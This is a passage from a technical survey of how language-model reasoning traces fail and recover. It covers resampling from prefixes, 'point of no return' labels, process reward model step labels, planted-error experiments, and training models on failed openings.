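| High | Low | The supposedly valid text lost most of the chance of success, as the prefix reading claims |
| Low | Low | The problem reading is enough to explain the failure |
| Low | High | The prefix contains progress that the model rarely makes on its own |

A high share is strong evidence against the prefix reading only if the success probabilities are also reasonably high. In the set where each continuation has a 4.5% chance of success, 95% of traces recover at K = 64, yet more than 19 of every 20 continuations fail. Failure from those prefixes is therefore not *certain*, but it is still very likely. If all the traces were alike, the same share at K = 4 would require a success probability of about 53%, and failure would be neither certain nor very likely.

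A low share of correct continuations supports the view that the prefix caused the failures only after the experimenter has ruled out other explanations, such as a hard problem, a small K or a tight token limit. The most important step is to show that the model often succeeds when it is given the problem without the prefix.

When the success rate matches the problem-alone baseline, the valid text has on average neither helped nor hurt. If both rates are well above zero, the problem and prefix readings are wrong for the typical trace, but there is no reason to prefer resuming at the cut over starting again. The averages can hide large differences between traces. If the success rate rises from 30% to 60% in half the traces and falls from 30% to zero in the other half, the average stays at 30%, although the prefix reading is correct for the half that fell to zero. The comparison should therefore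 be made trace by trace, using success rates rather than shares at a large K, where both shares may be close to 100%.

Testing whether the error reduced the chance of success requires a third success rate, measured from a prefix that includes the error. If the success rate is already near zero before the error, the error can barely lower it, so we can't tell from that trace how harmful the error was.

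With all three rates, the experimenter can divide responsibility for a failure among the parts of the trace. Shen and colleagues divide each drop in success probability by the base pass rate. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time from the problem alone, 35% from the last valid prefix and 5% with the error included. The valid text then accounts for 12.5% of the loss, the error for 75% and everything after it for the remaining 12.5%. In a failed trace these shares always add up to 100%, and a negative share means that stretch of text made success more likely. The experimenter can see where most of the chance of success was lost without having to call the failure either determined or undetermined.

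### A checklist for published figures

- Find K and the definition of recovery. If K is missing, the figure shows only that some traces recovered.
- Check which traces the percentage covers. It could be all traces, all failed traces, or only failed traces with a marked error or a measurable drop.
- See whether the cut comes before or after the error. Only a cut after the error tests whether the error is fatal.
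- Look for the success rate from the problem alone, with the same K and the same remaining tokens. Without it, the recoveries may be ordinary pass@K.
- Look for the distribution of success rates and an interval that allows for the number of problems. For traces with no successes, work out the upper bound.
- If the experimenter chose the cut by its measured success rate, check that the final figure comes from new continuations.
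- Compare the temperature and token limit of the continuations with those of the original traces, and check what happened to unfinished answers.
- Calculate the share that guessing alone would produce at that K, and see whether anyone read the successful continuations.

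## Locating the step after which success stops being reachable

The *point of no return* in a failed trace is the earliest step from which the probability of success stays at or near zero for the rest of the trace. An experimenter can find it by estimating that probability at many prefixes of the trace. A judge's label marks only the step where the reasoning first became invalid, and the model may still have been able to reach the right answer after that step.

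Locating the step by resampling requires only a way to check final answers, not a judge, but it takes many more samples. For a trace of 20 steps, sampling eight continuations from the problem and eight from every second step takes 88 continuations in total.

### Step labels from sampled completions

The method comes from work on process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Training one requires a label for every step, and human labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produces the labels by sampling instead. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and has a language model finish the solution eight times from each step. The hard label marks a step as good if at least one completion is right. The soft label is the fraction of completions that are right.

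The authors compared the hard label with their own judgement on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four completions per step and their largest model, the two agreed 86% of the time, but agreement fell as they sampled more completions. They suspect the cause is false positives, steps that a person would call wrong but from which some completion still reaches the right answer. These add noise when training a model to recognise invalid steps, but unless the completions succeeded by lucky guesses, they also show that a model can recover from some wrong steps.

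Sampling from every step is slow, so Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search. They sampled completions from the middle of a failed solution. If at least one was right, they looked for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. They repeated this until one step remained. In their example, a quarter of the completions are right after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, so the search identifies step 7 as the error. With k completions per test and M steps, the number of completions grows with k log M instead of kM. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) further reduces the number of tests by choosing the starting point based on the question's difficulty.

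The binary search is reliable only if at least one sampled completion succeeds from every prefix before the error and none succeeds from any prefix after it. Luo and colleagues assume this. But if completions from a prefix succeed 10% of the time, eight samples will all fail 43% of the time, and the search will then continue in the wrong half. Bachmann and colleagues also found that the success probability can fall and rise again within one trace, so it may reach zero in several places.

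In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) sampled four completions from every step. They called the first step from which all four failed the "first pit", and described a pit as an irreversible error. Four failures are weak evidence of that, since the success probability could still be as high as 53%. If it stayed at 30% throughout a ten-step solution, the rule would wrongly find a pit 94% of the time. They acknowledge that a pit may be a correct step that the model is unable to build on. Using 32 completions instead of 4 didn't improve the trained model, so the imprecision hardly mattered for their purpose, which was to train models to avoid such steps.

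### The best reachable value

Subhnil and colleagues define the point of no return so that a temporary dip doesn't count. For each step t of a failed trace, they take the highest success probability at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

They call this the best reachable value. It never rises from one step to the next, so once it has fallen to their threshold of 0.1 it stays there. They sort failed traces into three types:

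- In a *capability gap*, the best reachable value is at most 0.1 from the start. None of the tested prefixes, early or late, had a success rate above 10%.
- In a *PIT*, the best reachable value starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or less partway through. The step where this happens is the PIT step.
- In a *near miss*, the best reachable value stays above 0.1 to the end. Even from the last recorded prefix, more than 10% of continuations reach the right answer.

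Here is an invented trace of 12 steps, with eight continuations from each tested prefix:

| Steps kept | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successes out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The PIT step is step 10. The first-pit rule would have chosen step 6, and a binary search that began at step 6 would have ignored all later steps.

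Step 10 is the better answer if the eight failures at step 6 were bad luck, or if the model made a mistake there and corrected it by step 8. If the two successes at step 8 were good luck, success may already have been out of reach at step 6. Chance failures therefore make the first pit too early, while chance successes make the PIT step too late. In practice, different rules often pick different steps. Another rule from earlier work picks the first step with the lowest estimated success probability, and Subhnil and colleagues found that it chose the PIT step in only 15.4% of PITs for one model and 12.5% for the other.

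A trace can count as a PIT even if the model fails from the problem alone, as long as it succeeds often enough from some later prefix. This is because the best reachable value at the start is the maximum over the whole trace. Refuting the problem reading therefore requires the base pass rate, not just a PIT label.

### How the failures divided

Subhnil and colleagues applied these definitions to the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight reasoning models. They used 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Most came from DeepMath-103K and had a difficulty rating of at least 7, and the rest came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of school competition problems. Each model produced 144,000 traces, usually four per problem. The smaller model got 28,699 traces wrong (about 20%), and the larger one got 24,871 wrong (about 17%).

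They split the traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens. They then sampled eight continuations from the problem alone, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that. They retested some prefixes with 16 continuations.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gap | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| PIT | 39.2% | 38.2% |
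| Near miss | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Median position of the PIT step | 70% of the way through | 75% of the way through |

The paper states the shares of capability gaps, and the other two shares follow from its counts of PIT steps (11,260 and 9,508). Fewer than half of the failed traces were recoverable at any tested point. Most of the recoverable traces became unrecoverable before the end, typically at a late step.

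These shares change by less than two percentage points for any threshold between 0.05 and 0.10. The number of continuations matters more. Some of the smaller model's traces were also labelled in a separate, smaller collection, with only four continuations per prefix, or eight on retesting. Of the PITs in that collection, 815 were also labelled in the main one, where 84 had a different type, and 76 of those were capability gaps. With four continuations, one lucky success is enough for a capability gap to be labelled a PIT.

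Many PITs never had a good chance of success. In about a third of them, no tested prefix had a success rate above 25%. A little over a third had a rate above 50% at some point, and even this share may be an overestimate because it is based on the highest of many noisy measurements. Just before the PIT step, the best reachable value was usually low. The typical PIT step therefore removes what is left of an already small chance of success, rather than ruining a promising solution.

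The 4,096-token limit on continuations may have created some of the capability gaps, because continuations from early prefixes can run out of tokens and late prefixes may already contain the mistake. Other capability gaps may come from flawed problems or grading errors. Capability gaps made up 77% of the smaller model's failures on MATH geometry problems but 50% of its failures on number theory problems from DeepMath-103K. A model that solves most problems in a set may fail mainly on the ones it can never get right, including any with a wrong reference answer. The two collections rate difficulty differently, so this comparison is only suggestive. The evidence of grading errors is clearer. In about one in ten of the smaller model's capability gaps and PITs, the grader could not parse the final answer, so some of those traces may not have failed.

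### Predicting the step without resampling

Since resampling is expensive, Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the PIT step from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They trained several probes, which are small networks that take hidden states as input and make a prediction. They compared these with a rule that ignores the content of the trace:

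predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps in the trace, and f is a fixed fraction fitted on other traces. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the PIT step.

No single probe beat this length rule. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained directly on PIT steps was correct 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. For Qwen3-8B, the only probe tested was trained on success rates, and it scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%. Averaging five of the Qwen3-4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points with one way of weighting the training data. With the other, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

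The hidden states may contain more information than these probes could use. The paper mainly attributes this to noisy PIT labels, which were estimated from 4 to 16 continuations from every second step. It also reports that the hidden states were read at the wrong positions. In about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one.

A live monitor would face a further difficulty, because the PIT step depends on what the model writes later. In the invented trace, someone watching at step 6 could not have known that the success rate would rise again by step 8. The paper proves that no function of the text so far can give the exact best reachable value unless that text already determines it. This limit does not explain why the probe trained on PIT steps did poorly, since the probe had the complete trace.

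For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right gave at least a 50% chance of a correct answer for 81% of PITs and 80% of capability gaps, but for only 47% of near misses. A second probe, trained partly on success rates, used the same hidden states and ranked PITs below near misses. The pattern may therefore depend more on how each probe was trained than on the model, so it may not show that unrecoverable traces end in misplaced confidence.

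A search based on resampling did better, landing within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4% of cases while testing an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. But the search used the same stored success rates that defined the PIT steps, so the result shows only that a few tests can usually reproduce a full scan, and leaves open whether the full scan found the right step.

### Dead ends that a solver can prove

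When every sampled continuation fails, a solution may be unreachable from that point, or the model may just be unlikely to find it. Sampling can't distinguish these cases, but for some puzzles a solver can. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied three such puzzles: ZebraLogic, where clues determine who lives in which house; the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24; and PlanBench, which asks for a sequence of permitted moves, such as restacking blocks.

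A language model translated each step of a trace into a formal operation. A conventional program then built a tree of the partial solutions and checked whether each one could still lead to a correct answer or was a dead end. In the 24 Game, for example, the program checked this by working through the arithmetic on the remaining numbers.

In one trace with the numbers 4, 6, 10 and 11, Qwen3-8B found (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) = 24. It then kept searching and tried 11 + 10 = 21, which left 4, 6 and 21. No arithmetic on those three numbers makes 24, but the trace was still recoverable because the model could return to the solution it had already written.

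In another trace, with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model noticed that 12 × 2 would work and looked for a way to make 2. It gave up without finding 8 − 7 + 1. A solution was still reachable from that point, but if every sampled continuation had missed it, a resampling experiment would have made it look unreachable here too.

Abandoning a good approach is often reversible. After leaving a partial solution that could still have worked, the model returned to it in 71% of cases on the 24 Game, 43% on ZebraLogic and 22% on PlanBench. If it had explicitly and wrongly rejected the approach, those rates fell to 18%, 21% and 1.5%, respectively. Yet traces with a wrongful rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task, which suggests that the model often found another route to a correct answer.

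The authors also counted how many failed traces had contained a complete, correct solution at some point. Across the three tasks, 17.7% had.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed traces that had contained a correct solution | 17.3% | 30.8% | 14.8% |
| Of those, settled on a wrong answer | 13.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% |
| Of those, ran out of tokens | 67.2% | 34.1% | 0.7% |
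| Average share of the text written after the solution | 18% | 64% | 51% |

(The remaining traces ended in other ways, for example without settling on any answer.)

Some failed traces reached the correct solution before they ended, so the mistakes they made before that point cannot have made failure inevitable. This is evidence against the view that early errors determine failure, and it requires no resampling. On ZebraLogic, most of these traces ran out of tokens, so a longer limit might have saved some of them.

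The counts depend on the translation of each step, which matched the reference labels for at least 89% of steps on every task. The text may also contain a correct solution that the model did not identify as correct. Li and colleagues did no resampling, so the success probability at that point is unknown.

### Why errors look early and losses look late

Zhu and colleagues found that more than 85% of failure onsets occurred in the first 30% of the trace, while Subhnil and colleagues put the median PIT step 70% to 75% of the way through. These results are compatible, because a step can be invalid without ending the model's chance of success.

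Suppose a trace has 15 steps and makes an error at step 3. Each later step gives the model a 10% chance of noticing the error and fixing it, after which it always succeeds. Right after the error, with 12 steps to go, the success probability is 72%. If the model still hasn't noticed the error, the probability falls to 47% after step 9, 19% after step 13, and 10%, the threshold, after step 14. A judge would correctly mark step 3 as the error, and the resampling method would correctly mark step 14 as the point where the success probability reaches the threshold.

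The resampling method also tends to place the loss too late. If the true success probability stays at 3% after the real loss, a test with eight continuations still has a 22% chance of exceeding the threshold. This can happen at many prefixes in a long trace, and the last prefix to exceed the threshold determines the PIT step. Retesting with 16 continuations cuts the risk to about 8%, but fewer than a fifth of the prefixes were retested. The token limit has the same effect, because the model may be unable to finish within 4,096 tokens from an early prefix but able to do so from a later one.

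The two figures also describe different sets of traces. The median position of the PIT step excludes capability gaps, which have no PIT step. Capability gaps make up more than half of all failures for both models, so if they counted as lost from the start, the median position across all failures would be zero. The loss comes late only among traces that had a measurable chance of success.

The models and problems differed too. Zhu and colleagues studied a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition problems, and its errors may come earlier for that reason. Errors are not always concentrated near the start. On the three puzzle tasks, Li and colleagues found 38% of the steps that contradicted the model's own earlier results in the last third of the trace. They counted every such step, though, while Zhu and colleagues counted only changes from valid to invalid reasoning.

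Developers of process reward models have also had trouble with labels based on sampled completions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on these labels did much worse than models trained on labels from people or a language model judge. Its remedy was to keep only the solutions where the judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the error was. *SCAN* (2025) also describes sampled labels as noisy. More sampling would reduce the noise, but some disagreement with labels from people or a judge would remain, because a model can recover from an invalid step or fail after a valid one.

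Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Subhnil and colleagues measured both positions on the same traces, so their figures can't show how long a typical trace remains recoverable after its first error. Experiments on software agents, covered in a later section, do compare judges' labels with measured drops.

### What a late loss says about determinism

The late PIT steps are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that early errors determine failure. Half of the smaller model's PITs remained recoverable until roughly 70% of the way through, and near misses remained recoverable to the end. Together, these two groups make up about a quarter of the model's failed traces. In those traces, failure was not yet certain after the first two thirds of the text, even when that text contained an error.

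For the capability gaps, the model may have had little chance of success even before it wrote anything. An early error could then have lowered that chance only slightly, which would support the reading that the problem itself, rather than an early error, caused the failure. But this depends on whether longer continuations would also have failed.

The results don't rule out the weaker claim that early errors cause most of the drop in success probability without making failure certain. A prefix counts as recoverable even if its success rate is only slightly above 10%, so failure could already be very likely long before the PIT step. Suppose an early error cuts the success probability from 60% to 15%, and a later step cuts it from 15% to zero. The later step is the PIT step, although the early error caused three quarters of the loss. Testing the weaker claim requires the size of every drop,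 but Subhnil and colleagues report only where the success rate last fell below the threshold.

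## Whether a model recovers once the error is in its text

Comparing the success rate when resampling from just after an error with the rate from just before it tests whether the model can recover from the error. In the algebra example, these cuts come after line 2 and after line 1.

The later cut should come directly after the error. A cut after line 4 would also keep the answer x = 35, so a low success rate there might only mean that the model rarely revises an answer it has already written. Many experimenters cut later than this, or at fixed fractions of the trace, so their success rates reflect both the error and everything the model built on it.

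The measured recovery rate also depends on which traces the experimenter resamples. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy to spot and it recovers from those 80% of the time, while it recovers from the other half only 10% of the time. Overall, it recovers from 45% of its errors. An experimenter who resamples only failed traces will mostly see the harder errors and will measure a recovery rate of about 23%. That is the right figure for estimating how often failed traces can be rescued, but it understates how often the model recovers from errors in general.

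### Wrong commitments and how often models escape them

Chen and colleagues compared cuts before and after the mistake in long traces on competition mathematics. They looked for *wrong commitments*, meaning false assumptions, unjustified leaps or improper simplifications that severely restrict the reasoning after them. Minor arithmetic slips do not count, so the sign error in line 2 would probably not qualify. GLM-4.7, a large language model, marked the earliest wrong commitment in each trace. It also marked *self-repair windows*, which are later passages where the reasoning model questioned the commitment, checked it or tried another approach.

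Of 484 failed traces from four models, 89% contained a trap, meaning a wrong commitment that the model never corrected. The share was 93% for the smallest model (4 billion parameters) and 80% for the largest (120 billion).

All 484 traces had failed, so the 89% figure leaves out every trace in which a model made a wrong commitment and recovered. It therefore isn't the probability that a wrong commitment leads to failure. GLM-4.7 also saw the correct answer and was told to find exactly one trap per trace, though it was allowed to find none. A judge with the answer and those instructions will find a bad assumption in most wrong solutions.

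Recovery seems to have been fairly common on some problems in a larger dataset from the same paper, which includes correct traces. On 200 of these problems, three of the four models answered correctly and one did not. After filtering, 591 traces from these 200 problems remained, and 313 of them contained a wrong commitment. Only one model failed on each problem, so at most 200 of the 313 can be failed traces. In at least 113 traces, then, the model escaped the commitment and reached the right answer, which is at least 29% of the correct traces on these problems. The filtering had already removed 406 traces from the whole dataset because they reached the right answer even though GLM-4.7 had labeled the model as never escaping its wrong commitment.

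The *escape probability* measures how hard a commitment is to escape. It is the share of 36 continuations per trace, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, that reached the right answer. The continuations started from up to nine self-repair windows, and any left over started from random points after the commitment. The escape probability is therefore an average over many prefixes in the later part of the trace, and gives little information about the chance of recovery directly after the error.

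The authors then compared three places to cut, with the same amount of sampling for each:

| Where the continuations started | 4B model | 8B model | 20B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the predicted start of the wrong commitment | 13.9% | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| At self-repair windows after it | 9.5% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| At random points in the trace | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

Chen and colleagues argue that once a wrong assumption is in the text, the model's later reasoning stays consistent with it. Even when the model tries to check its work, it tends to rationalise the assumption. In one geometry problem, a model assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. When restarted from just before that assumption, it worked out the actual shape and found the right answer.

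The table supports a more limited conclusion, because keeping the commitment lowered the success rate by 62% for the 20B model but by only 37% for the 8B model and 32% for the 4B model. The two smaller models kept most of their chance of success, though that chance was small, since more than four in five of their continuations failed even from the earlier cut. The problems may have been too hard for these models, but the paper does not report how often they succeed when given only the problem.

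The cuts were also imprecise. Chen and colleagues placed them using a small model they had trained to predict where the wrong commitment begins. When the model detected a commitment, it picked the exact segment 29% of the time and came within three segments 55% of the time, in traces averaging 56 segments. If a cut came too late, the supposedly clean prefix still contained the commitment, which would make the commitment look less harmful than it was. If it came too early, it also removed sound work.

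Random cuts did worst, although some of them must have fallen before the commitment. This may be because self-repair windows are unusually good places to resume, since the model's text there already contains doubts about its approach. If so, the rates in the middle row overstate the chance of recovery from a typical point after the commitment.

### Early commitments were easier to escape

Wrong commitments were concentrated near the start of the trace, with 44.4% in the first fifth, but these early ones were the least harmful. In a subset of the traces, the escape rate was 16% to 20% for commitments in the first fifth and 10% to 11% for those in the last fifth. The correlation between position and escape rate was −0.69, and the reported p-value of 0.026 implies that the authors calculated it over about ten groups of traces.

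The authors' explanation is that an early commitment leaves the model more room to reconsider. The token limit probably contributed too, since the prefix and continuation shared 32,000 tokens, and a longer prefix left fewer for the continuation.

This result is some evidence against early-error determinism. If errors were fatal because they came early, the escape rate should have been lowest for the earliest commitments.

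### Continuing from a wrong start

*SteadyThought* (2026) describes a test that seems not to be limited to failed traces. The authors had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge the first line of thought in each response, kept the responses where it was wrong, and made the model being tested continue from there. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Zhu and colleagues studied, reached the right answer in 13.2% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 23.5%.

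After training intended to reduce needless switching between approaches, these rates rose to 20.3% and 26.6%, and the continuations became about 30% shorter. Recovery therefore does not depend on frequent changes of direction, at least in these two models.

Traces that nobody has cut or resampled show a similar pattern. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models were right 96% to 99% of the time when no reasoning failure was detected in the trace. When at least one was detected, reasoning models were right 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On tasks where step-by-step work helps, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models, which had not learned to reason at length. Ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test that the authors describe as pattern matching.

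Neither comparison isolates the effect of the error, because neither includes the success rate from the problem alone.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues measured that rate, though they did not mark where the errors were. For each of 131 questions from the MATH500 problem set, they took one wrong trace, cut it at every 10% of its length from 10% to 90%, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. Before the paper's own training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B succeeded 50.3% of the time from the question alone and 38.3% of the time after the first 30% of a wrong trace. Its success rate tended to fall further with longer prefixes.

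So continuing from almost the first third of a wrong trace reduced the model's chance of success by only about a quarter. Some decline is unavoidable even if no single step caused the failure, because the success rate from the question alone averages over all the openings the model might write, and openings that led to failure are worse on average. Openings that led to success tend to be better, and the model succeeded 70.3% of the time when it continued from the first 30% of a correct trace.

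The model could solve each of these questions at least some of the time. *Re²* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cut wrong responses at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and compared the continuations with fresh attempts at the same problem. For most responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly at the 20% cut, and it dropped further as the prefix got longer. The paper concludes that a model is unlikely to recover from critical early mistakes, no matter how many tokens it generates. But a significant drop can still leave a good chance of success, as it did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

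### Training on failed openings

To train the model to recover from wrong openings, Kim and colleagues started with 2,147 problems that it already solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts. From each problem they took one wrong trace and cut it at the point from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right answer from these prefixes. In a variant that took less compute, they cut every wrong trace at half its length.

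For comparison, they trained one model on the same problems without prefixes, and another on 2,147 harder problems that the original model solved about half the time.

| Training | Success from the question alone | After 30% of a wrong trace | After 30% of a correct trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Same problems, no prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Harder problems, no prefixes | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
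| Wrong prefixes, cut near 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

A wrong opening lowered the model's score by 12.0 points before it was trained on wrong prefixes, and by 6.5 or 3.3 points afterward. Practice on harder problems raised its general accuracy almost as much as that training did, but a wrong opening then lowered its score by 16.9 points. Better recovery therefore does not come only from being better at mathematics.

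A drawback of the training was that the model also benefited less from correct openings, so the gap between a correct opening and a wrong one shrank from 32 points to 19 or 16. The model now depended less on what it had already written, whether right or wrong.

The slower decline could partly reflect where the errors were, because each model continued from its own wrong traces. Training may have removed some early errors and left later ones, in which case the first 30% of a wrong trace would more often be free of errors.

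### Recovery with outside help

A model may fail to recover because it cannot find the right solution or because it does not abandon the wrong one. An experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) bears on this difference. The authors cut traces on hard MATH problems after an error that two judges had marked, with 50 cases at each of three scales. They then sampled four continuations, giving the model a correct solution to the problem, a solution to a different problem on the same subject, or no solution.

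The recovery rate was 59.5 to 70.5 percentage points higher with the matching solution than with the mismatched one. The mismatched solution was no better than none, so the benefit did not come from having more mathematics in the prompt. The model could have copied the answer, so this is weak evidence of better reasoning. But it shows that an error in the text rarely prevents a model from recovering when the right solution is available.

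Much less information can also help, depending on how the model receives it. Jeon and colleagues took Qwen3-4B's failed traces on the 2026 AIME and added a short text at the point where each trace was cut off. They tried "Wait", "Hmm", unrelated words such as "turtle", and an instruction to solve the problem another way. These texts made little difference when added to the model's own reasoning, but they raised the success rate substantially when sent as a new user message.

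The new message contained nothing about where the error was or how to fix it, and the faulty reasoning was still in the context. An ordinary continuation therefore underestimates what the model can do after an error, because it only measures whether the model recovers unprompted. That is the right test of how the original trace would have ended, but not of whether the model could still have recovered.

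### Errors that the experimenter plants

Finding a model's own errors requires a judge, and such errors are hard even to define, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They and others avoided the problem by inserting faulty text themselves. Their results range from nearly complete recovery to severe failure, largely because they inserted very different kinds of text.

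Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the most optimistic results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces by nine reasoning models, cut them at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and disturbed the last step. In some cases, another model wrote a faulty next step or a false mathematical fact. In others, they inserted random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph. A trace counted as robust if at least five of eight continuations were right.

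On 600 mathematics problems, most models recovered nearly every time. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning. But recovery made the reasoning longer. A false fact made QwQ-32B's reasoning 18% longer and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was also the least robust, 66% longer.

These conditions were very favourable to recovery, because the authors kept only problems that all nine models had solved and planted each error after text from a correct solution. Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In their example problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number 12 less than 9N. The authors give "500 + N is 12 less than 9N" as the faulty step, but it is correct.

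Von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's disturbed trace, cut at 30%. Robustness depended far more on which model continued the trace than on which had written the prefix. QwQ-32B was robust in 97.1% of cases when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces and in 99.3% when it continued its own. The smaller model was robust in 67.1% of cases when it continued QwQ-32B's traces and in 65.3% when it continued its own.

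The wording of the prefix also had an effect. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", became more frequent right after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the trace up to the cut, these expressions largely disappeared, and they stayed rare in the continuations. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted errors did, even though it was meant to preserve the content. But adding "Wait" after a faulty step helped little, raising robustness on logic problems by less than one percentage point.

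Yang and colleagues found much poorer recovery. They inserted an entire wrong line of reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, often including its final answer, into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and let them continue. Accuracy fell steeply from a baseline above 70%. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but accuracy still reached at most about half the baseline. A general instruction to look out for mistakes made almost no difference.

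This corresponds to a cut at the end of a failed trace, after the model has drawn its conclusion. It is a harsh test of recovery and gives little evidence about what happens directly after an error. The models were also poor at judging whether such reasoning was correct when the authors asked them directly, so they may have failed to recover because they did not recognise the mistake.

A model that can recognise a problem does not always recover from it. Yang and colleagues also planted the opening of a solution to a completely different question. Large models almost always identified this text as irrelevant when asked, but often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. In 29 of the 30 failures the researchers read, the 70-billion-parameter model reconsidered at least once, but only to check details within the irrelevant solution.

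Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ran a similar test on 15 models. They interrupted a correct trace with part of the same model's reasoning about another question. On questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. Models with better benchmark scores were not better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest average score, solved only 33.4% of these questions after the interruption, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved 98.4%.

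Interruptions at the start lowered accuracy the most. Models usually begin by restating the question, and an interruption there removes the restatement. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average accuracy rose above 83.5% for all but two models. An early interruption can therefore do harm because it removes the restatement, rather than because the model builds on the interruption for longer.

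### Why planted errors may differ from a model's own

A model's own errors are concentrated on problems that are difficult for it, at steps where the preceding text made the wrong move likely. If the model has learned a theorem incorrectly, the same flaw can cause the error and prevent the model from detecting it. A planted error usually doesn't come from such a flaw, so the model may be able to recognize that the statement is false, especially on a problem it always solves.

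Planted text can also stand out, because it may differ in style from what the model would write or contradict correct work a few lines earlier. Expressions of doubt became more common after a disturbance, which fits this explanation, although some of them followed harmless changes. For these reasons, a single planted mistake in a correct trace probably makes recovery look easier than it would be after the model's own mistake.

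Long or irrelevant insertions may instead make recovery harder. A model rarely switches to another question on its own, so it may not have learned in training how to return to the original one. A complete wrong solution also contains far more misleading text than a single error.

The effect of position seems to differ too. Von Recum and colleagues found that early disturbances did more damage than late ones, but Chen and colleagues found that models escaped early commitments more often. A disturbance late in a correct trace comes after most of a sound solution, perhaps including the answer, whereas the text before a late error in a failed trace may already contain other mistakes.

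Planted errors are still useful for comparing models, because the experimenter can give every model the same error. But estimating how often a model can't recover from real errors requires errors the model made itself. Ko and colleagues come closest to a clean comparison by cutting the text just before and just after a single harmful token.

### Whether the same wrong answer comes back

If an error fixed the outcome, continuations from late in a failed trace should keep reaching the same wrong answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by cutting traces after 75% of their tokens, sampling one new continuation from each, and checking whether it gave the original answer again. They tested five models on three mathematics competitions and a set of science olympiad problems.

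Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 95.5% for right answers and 61.7% for wrong ones on AIME 2025, and 66.0% and 22.3% on the science problems. Problem difficulty does not explain the gap, because the averages include only problems the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly.

In 17 of the 20 combinations, models resampled from three quarters of the way through a failed trace reached the same wrong answer less than half the time. A different answer can also be wrong, so these figures do not give the recovery rate. They are evidence against the idea that a model that has made an error typically follows a fixed path to one wrong answer. The same wrong answer returned more often in mathematics (roughly 25% to 60% of the time) than in science (roughly 15% to 40%). Iwase and colleagues suggest that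 a miscalculation may stay consistent when the model continues from it, while gaps in scientific knowledge lead to more varied answers.

The difference between right and wrong answers is useful when a model attempts a problem many times and the most common answer wins. Iwase and colleagues give more weight to an answer that returns after the cut. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the base pass rate, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. When the original and the new continuation disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so these pairs cancel out. Pairs that agree on the right answer make up p × r_C of the total, and pairs that agree on the wrong one make up (1 − p) × r_W. With enough samples, the right answer therefore wins if

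p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

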